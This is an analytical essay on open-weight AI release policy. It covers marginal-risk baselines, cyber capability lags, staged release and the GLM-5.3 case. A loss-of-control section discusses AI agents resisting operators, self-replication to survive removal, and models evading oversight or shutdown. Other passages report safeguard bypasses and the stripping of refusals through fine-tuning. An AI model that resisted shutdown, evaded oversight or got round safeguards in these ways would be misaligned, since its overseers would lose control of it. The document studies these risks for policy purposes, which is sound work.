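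The rest of the disagreement is about what to do while evidence is missing. Kapoor and colleagues want more research before anyone claims a large marginal risk, though they admit that their method covers only known kinds of harm. Seger and colleagues put most emphasis on the fact that release is irreversible, whereas a developer that waits can still publish later, when defences have improved. But people go without the benefits in the meantime. The argument for delay is therefore strongest where the possible harm is extreme and the benefit would be much the same a few months later.

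### The choice of baseline

The same release can look harmless or alarming depending on the baseline. Three are in common use.

| Baseline | What the comparison measures | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Older tools, without language models | What open models have added altogether | The latest release gets the blame for earlier ones |
| Open models that people can already download | What this release adds | Earlier increases drop out of sight |
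| The same model on a hosted service | What publishing the weights adds | Safeguards on the service may fail |

OpenAI, for example, found that gpt-oss added little to what other open models could already do. But according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the best models of the time, open and closed, scored within five percentage points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts on one test of practical biological knowledge. Compared with a world without language models, all of them might have added a good deal.

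The second baseline can mislead. Suppose attackers attempt some crime 1,000 times a year and succeed 10 times. Three developers then publish models one after another, each slightly more useful to the attackers than the last.

| Situation (invented figures) | Successes a year | Added by the latest release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any release | 10 | – | – |
| After the first release | 13 | 3 | 3 |
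| After the second | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| After the third | 19 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose misuse would lead to ten successes without any of three releases, and each release adds three more. If each developer may add up to five, all three releases pass, although together they add nine. Later releases look even smaller in percentage terms, since the first raises the number of successes by 30% and the third by 19%, while the total rises by 90%. Now suppose the third developer had instead offered its model through a hosted service, and misuse of the service would have brought the total to 17. It is then correct to say that the third release adds nine successes compared with the start, three compared with existing open models, and two compared with hosting.

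The example also holds the number of attempts at 1,000. If cheaper models doubled the attempts and the success rate stayed at 1.9%, there would be 38 successes.

According to Tse and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases into a substantial one, even when each release looks acceptable by itself. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically check whether the accumulated trend has changed the threshold for release.

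Developers might reply that defences improve as well, but this helps their case only if the releases prompted the improvement. Suppose defenders learned to stop two more attacks after each release, so that 13 attacks succeeded at the end instead of 19. If defenders would have made the same progress anyway, only four attacks would have succeeded without the releases, and the releases would still have added nine.

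Another reply is that somebody else would soon have published a similar model. This can be a fair point about a single decision. If an equivalent model would have appeared four months later, the third release adds its three successes a year for only a third of a year, or one success in total. But every developer can say this about every other. If they all act on it, all the models are released, and by this reasoning no developer is responsible for the nine successes.

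The method allows for these difficulties because Kapoor and colleagues let the assessor choose baselines other than the present. A developer can compare its model with today's open models and with those available at a fixed earlier date, such as the start of 2024, and publish both results. The comparison with today's models shows what the developer's own decision would change, while the earlier baseline shows whether the total risk added since then is approaching a level that nobody would have accepted in one step.

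### How far open models trail closed ones

If an attacker can already use an equally capable closed model, publishing the weights removes the provider's controls but does not give the attacker a new capability. If open models lag behind closed ones, defenders have time to prepare between the release of a closed model and the release of the first open model that matches it. Several groups have tried to measure this lag.

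Researchers at Epoch AI estimate that the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. They compared models using their Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. For each day, they measured the lag from the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that day's highest-scoring open-weight model. Their previous estimate of the average lag, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

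Their test was lenient. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When they required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, between two closed models from November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5). By these scores alone, K2.6 was about five months behind at release. But the margins of error overlap so much that the lenient test can match it with later models.

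Epoch AI gives two reasons the true lag may be longer. First, open models tend to do worse on benchmarks whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Second, developers of closed models do not always release their best models, and the index covers only models with enough public results.

A general index is a poor guide to any particular danger. For cyberattack, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, provides better evidence. It reports AISI's own tests of two open-weight models, Z.AI's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The first part had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw, exploiting it or breaking weak encryption. A technical person with little knowledge of security could do 18 of them, while eight needed an expert with at least ten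 years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, released five months before V4-Pro.

The second part used simulated networks, in which a model had to carry out a long attack without help. One of them, The Last Ones, is a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than a weaker Anthropic model released seven months before it.

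AISI estimates the overall lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because there were few networks and because a model that stalls may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan. The networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and says it probably slightly underestimated their abilities.

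Other estimates are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research put the lag at about 5.7 months in a study with 291 offensive cyber tasks. In October 2026, Epoch AI placed GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, six to seven months behind on a cyber version of its index.

| Test | Open models tested | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general index | Best available, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
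| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Nearly 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, offensive cyber tasks | Open models | About 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, cyber index | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, objects that public comparisons run models in simple, uniform test programs, without the scaffolds their developers trained them in, such as Claude Code. This could make the lag look larger or smaller than it is, depending on which models lose more performance.

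All these figures give the age of the closed models that today's open models can match, so they do not show when an open model will match today's best closed ones. That limit matters because closed models made an unusually large advance in cyber ability in April 2026, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. AISI says its results do not predict whether open models will repeat that advance. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

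If closed models become dangerous and open models stay six months behind, open models will become dangerous six months later, so a steady lag is not reassuring in itself. The delay is longer for people without servers. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics processor matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

Price can matter as much as ability, because it affects how many attempts a user can afford. On tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, Opus 4.5 cost AISI's testers $12.50 per task, while V4-Pro would have cost $0.28 at DeepSeek's advertised price, about one forty-fifth as much. On the tasks that GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 shared, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but this hardly hindered the testers, who asked again.

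### The cyber assessment in late 2026

These results change several answers in the February 2024 assessment. At the fourth step, Kapoor and colleagues had found no known case of successful misuse. Since then, GLM-5.3 has produced working attacks on Firefox, which Epoch AI estimates cost roughly $1,000 each. Researchers did this, not criminals, and automating attacks on known flaws is a different threat from searching for unknown ones. But it is direct evidence of an ability that would help an attacker, even one with a modest budget.

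The assumption that defenders have better tools is still partly true. The best closed models are months ahead of released ones, and defenders with access to them can find and repair flaws first. But many defenders lack that access or cannot act in time on what they find. Browser makers can shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it to users, which is an answer at the fifth step, but an organisation that takes months to install updates gets little benefit from this.

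A developer should therefore not reuse the 2024 finding of low marginal risk. The marginal risk depends on the model. A model that only equals GLM-5.3 probably adds little to what attackers can already download, unless it is much cheaper or easier to run. A model that repeated Mythos Preview's advance could add a great deal, because no open model has been shown to have that ability.

### Benefits, by the same measure

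Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method gives no way to weigh marginal risk against marginal benefit, or to count what people lose if a developer does not release a model. An assessor who adds the benefits should use the same baseline for both. A developer who argues that attackers already have equally good open models must accept that researchers and businesses have them too. The marginal benefit can still differ from the marginal risk, because a model that is better at Thai or at reading medical scans may be very useful to some people without helping attackers.

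Some research on how models work internally, and on their security, is impossible without the weights. AISI uses open-weight models in its own safety research. A downloaded model also stays the same, so other scientists can repeat an experiment years later, whereas developers of closed models regularly retire them. Safety filters can also obstruct research. Kapoor and colleagues mention researchers who needed a model that would produce abusive language so they could simulate human behaviour online. Seger and colleagues argue that developers could instead give researchers and auditors special access. That would allow some of this work, but the developer would decide who gets access. Some studies also need the training data as well as the weights.

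**Privacy.** A hospital or bank can run a downloaded model on its own computers and never send records to another company. Users of a hosted model have to trust the provider's promises about storage, and Kapoor and colleagues note that providers are not always open about their practices. A hosted model is therefore a poor substitute, particularly where the law requires data to stay on the premises or there is no reliable internet connection. However, an existing open model may already be good enough.

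Releasing weights can help competition, because small companies can build products on a model that they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues calculate that training Meta's Llama 2 family took 3.3 million hours of processor time, worth about $6 million at the cloud prices of February 2024. Open models also give customers an alternative to closed ones and, going by the AISI figures, can save them a lot of money. Widespread adaptation may make it less likely that many products fail in the same way because they rely on one provider's model. But if most firms adapt the same open model, their products can share its faults too. Publishing weights also does little to change the fact that only a few companies make the chips. And developers of open models usually don't get the user feedback that helps closed developers improve their models.

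Open release also lets more people decide how a model should behave. A closed developer sets one policy for all its users, while people who download a model can adapt it to local customs or a neglected language. They can also remove its refusals, so this benefit cannot be separated from the risk of misuse.

**Defence.** Security teams can run an open-weight model on their own systems, adapt it and keep using it if a provider closes their account. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

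Papadatos, a critic quoted in The Next Web, calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn't open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that attackers adapt faster than defenders. A ransomware gang, which locks victims' files and demands payment, can change its tactics in a week, but a hospital can't change its defenses that quickly.

The Hugging Face case shows that an open-weight model can be useful in a real emergency. It does not show how much the openness contributed, since a closed model might have done the work as well or better. Finding out would require comparing the two on the same incident, including delays, refusals and the sensitivity of the data. Hugging Face also has more AI expertise than almost any other potential victim, so Papadatos's hospital is the harder and more important test. On the other hand, the attack came from a company that keeps its leading models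 closed, which supports Kapoor and colleagues' warning against assuming that closed models are safe.

Tse and colleagues reach no general conclusion about whether open models help or harm defence. They think this depends on whether defenders adapt faster, and in more places, than open models improve and attackers obtain them. For a particular release, a developer can help defenders by giving them the model first.

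### The dispute over loss of control

Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, whereas loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot stop it. The sources disagree about whether publishing weights makes loss of control more likely.

Sharkey and colleagues consider the spread of highly capable systems dangerous in itself, whether a developer publishes the weights, a thief steals them or a future system copies itself elsewhere. They think that once such systems are widespread, it would be extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to protect society from the harm. They want developers to track and secure every copy of a highly capable model, which nobody can do after an open release. They would therefore allow open release only if the developer had first demonstrated that the model was safe.

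Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework for lack of evidence, but promise to add it if that changes. The framework's companion does include loss of control among its "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes. Tse and colleagues would suspend the release of any model that crossed one of these lines.

The two positions are therefore closer than they seem. Sharkey and colleagues are mostly concerned with systems more capable than those of 2023, while Tse and colleagues report the current evidence on what open release adds to closed release. Other authors have also been cautious about the risks of more capable systems. Kapoor and colleagues set aside AI takeover scenarios as speculative. Seger and colleagues include a model's ability to spread itself among the possible extreme risks, but call it more speculative than the others.

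Release could add to the risk because nobody can shut down every copy of a public model, whereas a company can shut down a misbehaving agent that it hosts. Among thousands of operators, some will give an agent money, accounts and permission to act alone, and some will undo the training that made it obey. But the main danger may come from closed models. The most capable systems are closed, so a system that can resist its operators will probably appear first at a developer that keeps its weights private. Researchers also use open weights to study why models misbehave, which may help prevent it.

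A closed model would need to copy itself to escape from its developer. People have already copied a public model, so it has no need to escape, though the ability to copy itself could still help it survive an operator's attempt to remove it. Self-replication tests are therefore more useful for assessing the security of closed models than for assessing the effect of publishing weights.

The lack of evidence that release adds risk is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because developers cannot observe downloaded models and an operator who loses control of an agent for an hour may tell nobody. An assessor cannot put a number on the marginal risk until somebody counts such incidents for the same model, with the same tools, on a hosted service and on private machines. A fixed limit is more practical here. If a model evades oversight or resists shutdown in testing, the developer should keep the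 weights private, even if another open model behaves just as badly.

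## Choosing a form of release and planning for what follows it

A developer who is unwilling to publish a model's weights, or has not yet decided whether to, can still let other people use the model. Several forms of access lie between a closed service and a free download, and they differ in what users get and what the developer can later take back.

### From a closed service to a free download

Solaiman (2023) studied generative AI systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022 and, in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, ranked the release options on six levels: fully closed, gradual or staged release, hosted access, access through the cloud or an API, downloadable, and fully open. Staged release is a schedule for moving between the other levels. Solaiman treats gating, which means selecting who gets access, as a separate choice that a developer can combine with a hosted service,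 an API or a download. The table arranges the options for someone planning a release.

| Form of release | What it grants | What the developer can still withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted chat | Conversation, and any tools the developer connects | Tools, accounts and the model itself |
| API | Users' own prompts, tools and scaffolds | Access to the model |
| API with fine-tuning | New versions of the model, kept on the developer's servers | Access to the model and to the new versions |
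| Vetted researchers on the developer's machines | Study of the weights and internal values, and experiments on them | Access, but not what the researchers have learned |
| Gated download | Any tool or modification, for approved recipients | Future downloads and updates, but no existing copy |
| Delayed weights | Hosted access at first, then any tool or modification for everyone | Everything until the weights come out, then only the hosted service |
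| Full release | Any tool or modification, for everyone | Only the developer's own hosted service |

Withdrawing access does not undo everything that people did with it. For example, outsiders used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of its GPT-3 models, and they would have kept that knowledge if OpenAI had closed the API the next day.

Thinking Machines Lab runs a fine-tuning service called Tinker. According to the company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (July 2026), users of such a service can bring their own data and training programs, while the provider keeps the weights, monitors use and can revoke their access. This gives users much of what they want from open weights, but it also lets them do more harm than they could through an ordinary API. Toh and Jain cite researchers who removed a closed model's safety training through its fine-tuning API. The provider therefore has to monitor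 the training data and the resulting models as well as the prompts.

Researchers who study a model's internal workings need closer access. *Beyond the Binary* recommends sandboxes where they can work with a model without receiving its weights. For models that exceed a safety threshold but have clear scientific value, it suggests letting only credentialed researchers download them. It cites as precedents dbGaP and UK Biobank, biomedical data repositories that vet their users and hold them to security standards.

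A gated download is harder to police than a sandbox. Approved users may pass the files to colleagues, and as Solaiman points out, the developer cannot fully monitor this. The gate still makes the files harder for other people to get, but a single leak can turn a gated download into a full release that nobody has prepared for.

Weights can also leak during a delayed release. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model before publishing the weights, and somebody leaked them after 12 days. OpenAI had more success with GPT-2 in 2019. Over nine months it published four versions of increasing size, while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. Solaiman estimates that substantial research of this kind takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. A delay is useful only if people do such research, or repair the weaknesses that the model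 could exploit, before the weights come out.

### Auditing each change in affordances

Sharkey and colleagues call for an audit of every expansion in a system's affordances, including each stage of a release. A developer would give the system first to trusted evaluators and later to the public, with a new deployment audit before each stage. An open release would also have to pass such an audit. They say that they put safety ahead of cost and political feasibility.

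The recommendation works well for a hosted system. If the developer wants to add a web browser, auditors can test the system with one, monitor it after the change and have the browser removed if something goes wrong. They compare what one known system can reach before the change, R(S₀, E₀), with what it can reach afterwards, R(S₀, E₁).

A full release is the last change in affordances that the developer controls. The audit before release must therefore cover everything later audits would have checked, as well as every version of the model that other people might make. After release, the auditors can no longer learn from a mistake and correct it.

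This difficulty is a reason to concentrate auditing on changes that nobody can reverse. A company that adjusts its hosted product every week could not wait for an outside audit each time, and a quick internal check is usually enough when it can undo the adjustment the same afternoon. Publishing weights, or sending them to a large group of approved users, warrants an external audit. The auditors should have the results of a worst-case evaluation and the authority to block the release.

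### What would block a release

Developers and researchers have proposed several rules for deciding when to stop. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, both for the model itself and for versions that others might make from it, including maliciously fine-tuned ones. The developer may publish the weights, with documentation and some monitoring of the effects.
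- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take measures to reduce it. The developer should restrict or stage the release, for instance by offering an API while it evaluates whether to publish the weights.
- **Red:** the model crosses a red line for cyberattack, biological or chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation or loss of control. The developer suspends the release and evaluates the model again.

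To set the thresholds, a developer weighs the conditions in which people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it enables them to do, and how much harm society can absorb. Tse and colleagues ask for an overall judgement and give no formula. A model that is acceptable in a society with strong defences may be unacceptable in one without them. But people in both can download a publicly released model on the same day, so a developer who considers only its home country will underestimate the risk.

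A further problem with the yellow zone, which Tse and colleagues recognise, is that most of the measures that make a yellow model tolerable stop working once its weights are released. A model can stay yellow for as long as its developer hosts it, but when deciding whether to release the weights, the developer has to assume that those measures are absent. Even after several stages, the model becomes green only if tests show that it is less dangerous than the developer feared or if defenders have become better prepared.

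Thinking Machines explicitly makes preparation a condition of release. It says the developer should choose, at each step, the most open form supported by the evidence about both the model and the readiness of the people who will have to defend against it. Selected defenders use the model early, and some may fine-tune it to build protective tools. Vetted safety researchers can examine its internals, and the public gets monitored access before anyone can download it. The sequence may stop at any point.

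Thinking Machines applied some of this to its models Inkling and Inkling-Small. It ran its own tests and gave four organisations early access. Scale AI looked for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for dangerous chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. Thinking Machines also fine-tuned versions of the models to comply with harmful requests, then reran its tests of dangerous skills on them. It concluded that neither model was likely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and published both. It gives these conclusions without the scores, so outsiders cannot check how close the comparison was.

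Thinking Machines acknowledges that staying behind the most dangerous existing models is "important but not sufficient". It also asked whether features such as image and audio input would make harmful abilities easier to use. It has promised a more detailed framework with stop conditions, but has not yet said what evidence should move a model to the next stage or halt it. Until it publishes that framework, its approach is a sensible way to gather evidence, but other developers cannot use it to decide when to refuse a release.

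Toh and Jain's September 2026 proposal is much more definite and sorts systems into tiers. Tier 1 is for learning, and its systems have deliberately limited abilities and, where appropriate, open weights. Tier 2 is for research and development, with open or gated weights depending on capability. Tier 3 is for systems at or near the frontier, and the public may not download their weights. An independent body assesses each system's capability, its autonomy, its field of use, and its declared purpose together with its safety record. The strictest of the four results decides the tier.

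This tier system is easy to apply to the strongest models, but it also restricts models that pose little danger. A system offered for autonomous operation belongs in Tier 3 even if it is weak, so the rule could prevent the open release of a small model that sorts parcels unattended. A system whose safeguards people can remove gets the narrowest access its tier allows, or moves provisionally to the next tier. People can remove the refusals of almost any open-weight model, so that condition hardly distinguishes dangerous models from harmless ones.

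| Proposal | What would block public weights | Who decides | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharkey and colleagues | An audit that fails to show the risks are small enough | Internal and external auditors | How small is small enough |
| Tse and colleagues | A red line, or risk that is tolerable only with controls that end on release | The developer | How to combine the four considerations |
| Thinking Machines | Material added risk, or defenders who are not ready | The developer | Stop conditions |
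| Toh and Jain | A Tier 3 result on any of four measures | An independent body | Weak systems that land in Tier 3 |

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety and security controls. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), selected security partners would use the model in controlled environments during those two weeks. The company also acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were released.

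The accounts disagree about who else had access. Tse and colleagues say that API access came only after the security partners' evaluation. But My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that customers could use GLM-5.3 from 14 August through Z.AI's coding products and API. The partners may have started before the announcement, or received a less restricted version. If neither is true, the partners had no separate stage of access in practice.

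Tse and colleagues claim that Z.AI finished its safety evaluations before publishing the weights, but they rely on the company's own statement of 14 August, which could only describe a plan. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, also describes a release after two weeks of evaluation with vetted partners, which would put it around 28 August. None of these accounts names the partners or gives their findings, so they don't show that the evaluation could have changed the decision to release. Setting the release date in advance suggests that Z.AI did not expect the evaluation to change it. OpenAI, by contrast, postponed the release of its open-weight model in 2025 and cited safety concerns, according to *Beyond the Binary*.

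Z.AI did publish evidence of what the model could do. It reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, and 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests whether it can turn them into attacks. The previous model, GLM-5.2, had scored 77.2% and 24.4%.

The company also said that its systems, working with Chinese security teams, had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge describes 1,097 of these as medium to high in severity, while Axios describes more than 1,000 as high or critical. At the time of the announcement, Z.AI had disclosed only 53 of the flaws, about 2%, and was still notifying projects about others. Some projects may have repaired flaws before disclosure, but for the rest, two weeks was little time to make repairs before anyone with the weights could search the same software.

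The delay also held back less than it seemed to. Z.AI's model card, *GLM-5.3*, says the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and owes all its improvement to further training. GLM-5.2's weights had been public since 16 June, according to CAISI, so a team with comparable data and methods could have started on a similar model two months earlier. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and five weeks later Z.AI had more than doubled the same base model's score on ExploitBench. It would therefore have been a serious mistake to treat CAISI's result as the limit of what GLM-5.2's weights could do.

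The model card says that the cyber ability was "emergent" and developed faster than Z.AI expected. That can mislead readers, since Axios reports that Z.AI deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks.

Independent tests appeared only after the weights were due for release. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic study of 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's Claude models with their safeguards in place. Fasano and colleagues conclude that the release significantly increases what malicious users can do, though they accept that defenders can benefit too. They also cite CAISI, which on 17 September assessed GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

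*Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports more of Anthropic's results. GLM-5.3 produced complete attacks on part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 of 410 for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. A smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computation. Anthropic's researchers also weakened the refusals in a copy of GLM-5.3, and the copy kept most of its ordinary abilities.

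Anthropic sells closed models and benefits if customers and governments distrust open ones, so its comparison of safeguards needs independent confirmation. CAISI's finding supports the claim about capability. About four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, an open model had nearly matched it on one benchmark. Developers can no longer assume that Mythos Preview's level of cyber ability exists only in closed models.

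Under Toh and Jain's rule, the public could not have downloaded GLM-5.3. Thinking Machines' reasoning about Inkling would not have justified the release either, because GLM-5.3 went beyond existing open models in a dangerous field. Z.AI would have needed evidence that defenders were ready. A clear judgment based on the zones would require the partners' results.

Staging the release let Z.AI warn the public, report flaws to the affected projects and offer to scan the code of open-source maintainers. But CAISI published its assessment 34 days after the announcement, and Anthropic published its tests after 46 days. A two-week delay can include outside assessment only if the assessors start well before the announcement. The developer should also make the release depend on their results rather than set a fixed date.

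### Who can still act after release

Once the weights are public, the developer becomes one of several parties with limited powers.

| Party | What it can still do | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Publish warnings and corrected versions, and help defenders | Copies that people have downloaded |
| Model repository | Remove files, check who uploads them and require information about their origin | Other sites and private copies |
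| Cloud provider | Identify customers, investigate abuse and close accounts | Models on private hardware |
| Modifier | Test the changed version and pass on its safeguards and licence terms | What later modifiers do |
| Deployer | Limit the system's tools and permissions, keep logs and shut it down | Anyone else's system |

Tse and colleagues regard identity checks and usage monitoring by distribution platforms and deployers as the main remaining means of control. A repository such as Hugging Face can monitor uploads and downloads, but usually not what users do with a model on their own computers. A cloud company that runs the model can monitor requests to it, but may see less when customers rent bare machines and install the model themselves.

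Monitoring is therefore patchy. Tse and colleagues explain that developers have no central point from which to observe the use of downloaded weights, citing *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4, March 2026), a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues for the US standards agency NIST. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers can monitor use indirectly by studying the abuse of similar hosted models, examining modified versions that people post publicly, and sharing early warnings with one another.

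Each method detects only some misuse, because people who abuse a hosted service know they may be watched, and people who build a weapon have no reason to post their modified model. These methods can reveal a new type of misuse but not how common it is. A developer who keeps a hosted version running after publishing the weights will still see some misuse directly.

Provenance researchers try to trace a modified model to its source. One method infers which base model a version comes from, another puts a watermark in the weights, and a third maps public repositories to show which models descend from which. If a dangerous modified model appears, such a map could help a repository find copies and descendants of that model. Tse and colleagues warn that people can defeat both watermarks and methods of inferring a model's origin with some effort. They consider these methods useful because they make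 anonymous misuse harder and help investigators afterwards.

A developer should plan for incidents before the release, because repositories and hosting companies may need days to agree on a response. The plan should name the person who receives reports, the contacts at the main repositories and cloud providers, and the defenders to warn privately before the public. It should also specify what would trigger each step. Releasing a corrected version helps if a flaw endangers the model's users, but it does little if the model has a dangerous ability, and the effort then has to go into repairing whatever the model can attack.

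Removing a model's files from a repository makes the model harder for newcomers to find, but determined users can look for copies elsewhere. It also cuts off researchers and businesses. Removal makes the most sense for a newly modified version with few downloads, and the least for a popular base model that people have been copying for months.

### How licence terms get lost

Developers also try to control later use through licences. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) distinguishes several types. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) allow modification but prohibit certain harmful uses, and generally require anyone who passes on a modified model to keep those prohibitions. The licences for Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma set their own limits on use, redistribution and commercial deployment. A no-derivatives licence lets people share the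 original model but not modified versions.

These terms have to be passed on with every modified version of a model. Suppose a developer releases a model under a RAIL licence that forbids surveillance. Someone fine-tunes it and uploads the result labelled "MIT", a permissive licence without that restriction. A third person merges that version with another model, and a company downloads the merged one. The company sees a permissive label and may never learn about the prohibition, even if everyone after the first modifier acted in good faith.

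The use restrictions of original models do not reliably carry over to modified versions that people upload again, according to *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, May 2026), which Tse and colleagues cite. An assessor should therefore not assume that a restriction will still be visible two or three modifications later.

Repositories could catch some of these errors automatically. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* compares each licence in a line of descent with the next and flags pairs that conflict, such as a no-derivatives licence followed by a different one. Vague labels such as "gpl" or "cc" make conflicts harder to detect because they omit the version, and terms differ between versions. The check also relies on provenance methods to establish which model descends from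 which, and a careful offender can defeat those methods.

Better documentation would help honest users. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes informational, normative and legal measures that developers and repositories can adopt themselves, but acknowledges that these cannot eliminate all later risks without ways to detect misuse and enforce the rules. *Beyond the Binary* reports that people allegedly used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes even though Meta's licence prohibited military use. A licence mainly helps a developer against a company that it can identify and sue.

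### What a rule should attach to

Lawmakers who want to reduce the risk could regulate the model, the act of release, the modifier, the host or the harmful use.

One advantage of a rule about **the model** is that dangerous ability can be measured, at least roughly, before anyone is harmed. Few developers can build the most capable models, so a regulator would supervise few companies and could leave everyone else alone. Toh and Jain's tiers largely work this way. But the rule applies to a version of a model whose abilities can change. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model but differ greatly in their ability to attack software, and a new scaffold can strengthen a model without changing its weights. A rule about capability alone also treats a model on a guarded server the same as one that anybody can download.

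The **act of release** is the last moment at which one identifiable organisation controls every copy of the model. That organisation also knows the model best and can afford to test it, so an audit of the kind Sharkey and colleagues propose can do the most good at this point. But a rule requiring such an audit binds only developers within the regulator's reach, and a model released elsewhere is available worldwide. A strict rule in one country may therefore drive users away from that country's developers without making attackers any less capable. The rule also does not cover stolen weights unless it requires developers to secure them.

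*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) takes this objection further, arguing that closing access moves the security problem to places that are less visible and harder to govern. It likens weights more to encryption software than to the centrifuges used to enrich uranium, because weights are digital files that spread instantly. The comparison is strong for models already published but weaker for future models, because the few developers who can train them need enormous amounts of hardware and cannot easily hide.

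A rule aimed at **the modifier** holds people responsible for what they changed. Someone who removes a model's refusals and teaches it to write malware is more clearly responsible for the result than the original developer, who may have taken every reasonable precaution. European law already treats some modifiers as providers. But modifiers are numerous and often anonymous, and users of a single tool for removing refusals have made thousands of altered models. Some modifiers also damage a safeguard by accident while training a model for something harmless. A duty to test every private experiment would mostly burden students and small firms, because they are the easiest to find.

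**Hosts** are fewer and have fixed addresses, and they keep some control over how a model is used after its release. The largest models need at least a rack of accelerators, so many of their users have to rent computing power. *The Open-Weight Paradox* recommends holding commercial distributors proportionately liable for foreseeable harm and putting controls on the hardware. To keep governments from using these controls for censorship, it also recommends approval by several countries, public logs, independent audits and expiry dates. However, hosts cannot see the models that people run at home, and those models are improving. Hosts that are liable for what criminals do may also turn away security engineers, because they cannot tell the two apart.

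Punishing **harmful use** interferes least with everyone else. Fraud and sabotage are crimes whichever model the offender used, so the law needs no definition of a dangerous model and does not become outdated when models improve. This approach works reasonably well when investigators can find the offender and courts can compensate the victim. It fails when the attacker is in a country where the authorities cannot reach them, or when the harm is so large that no later punishment would be adequate, and a longer sentence is unlikely to deter someone willing to release a pathogen.

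The best target for the law therefore depends mainly on how severe the harm is and whether anyone can repair it. For fraud, or for sexual images made without consent, the law should concentrate on offenders, people who publish models specialised for the abuse, and the sites that distribute them. Blocking the release of general models would have large downsides and prevent little abuse, since suitable models are already widely available.

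For mass-casualty weapons and attacks on essential services, the law should regulate the release of a model, because waiting for harmful use is too late. The rule should apply only to models that reach a set level of dangerous capability in a worst-case evaluation, so that harmless models are exempt. If it also applies to anyone who publishes a modified version above that level, a developer cannot avoid it by releasing a weaker model and having a partner do the dangerous training. People could still experiment privately, subject to ordinary criminal law.

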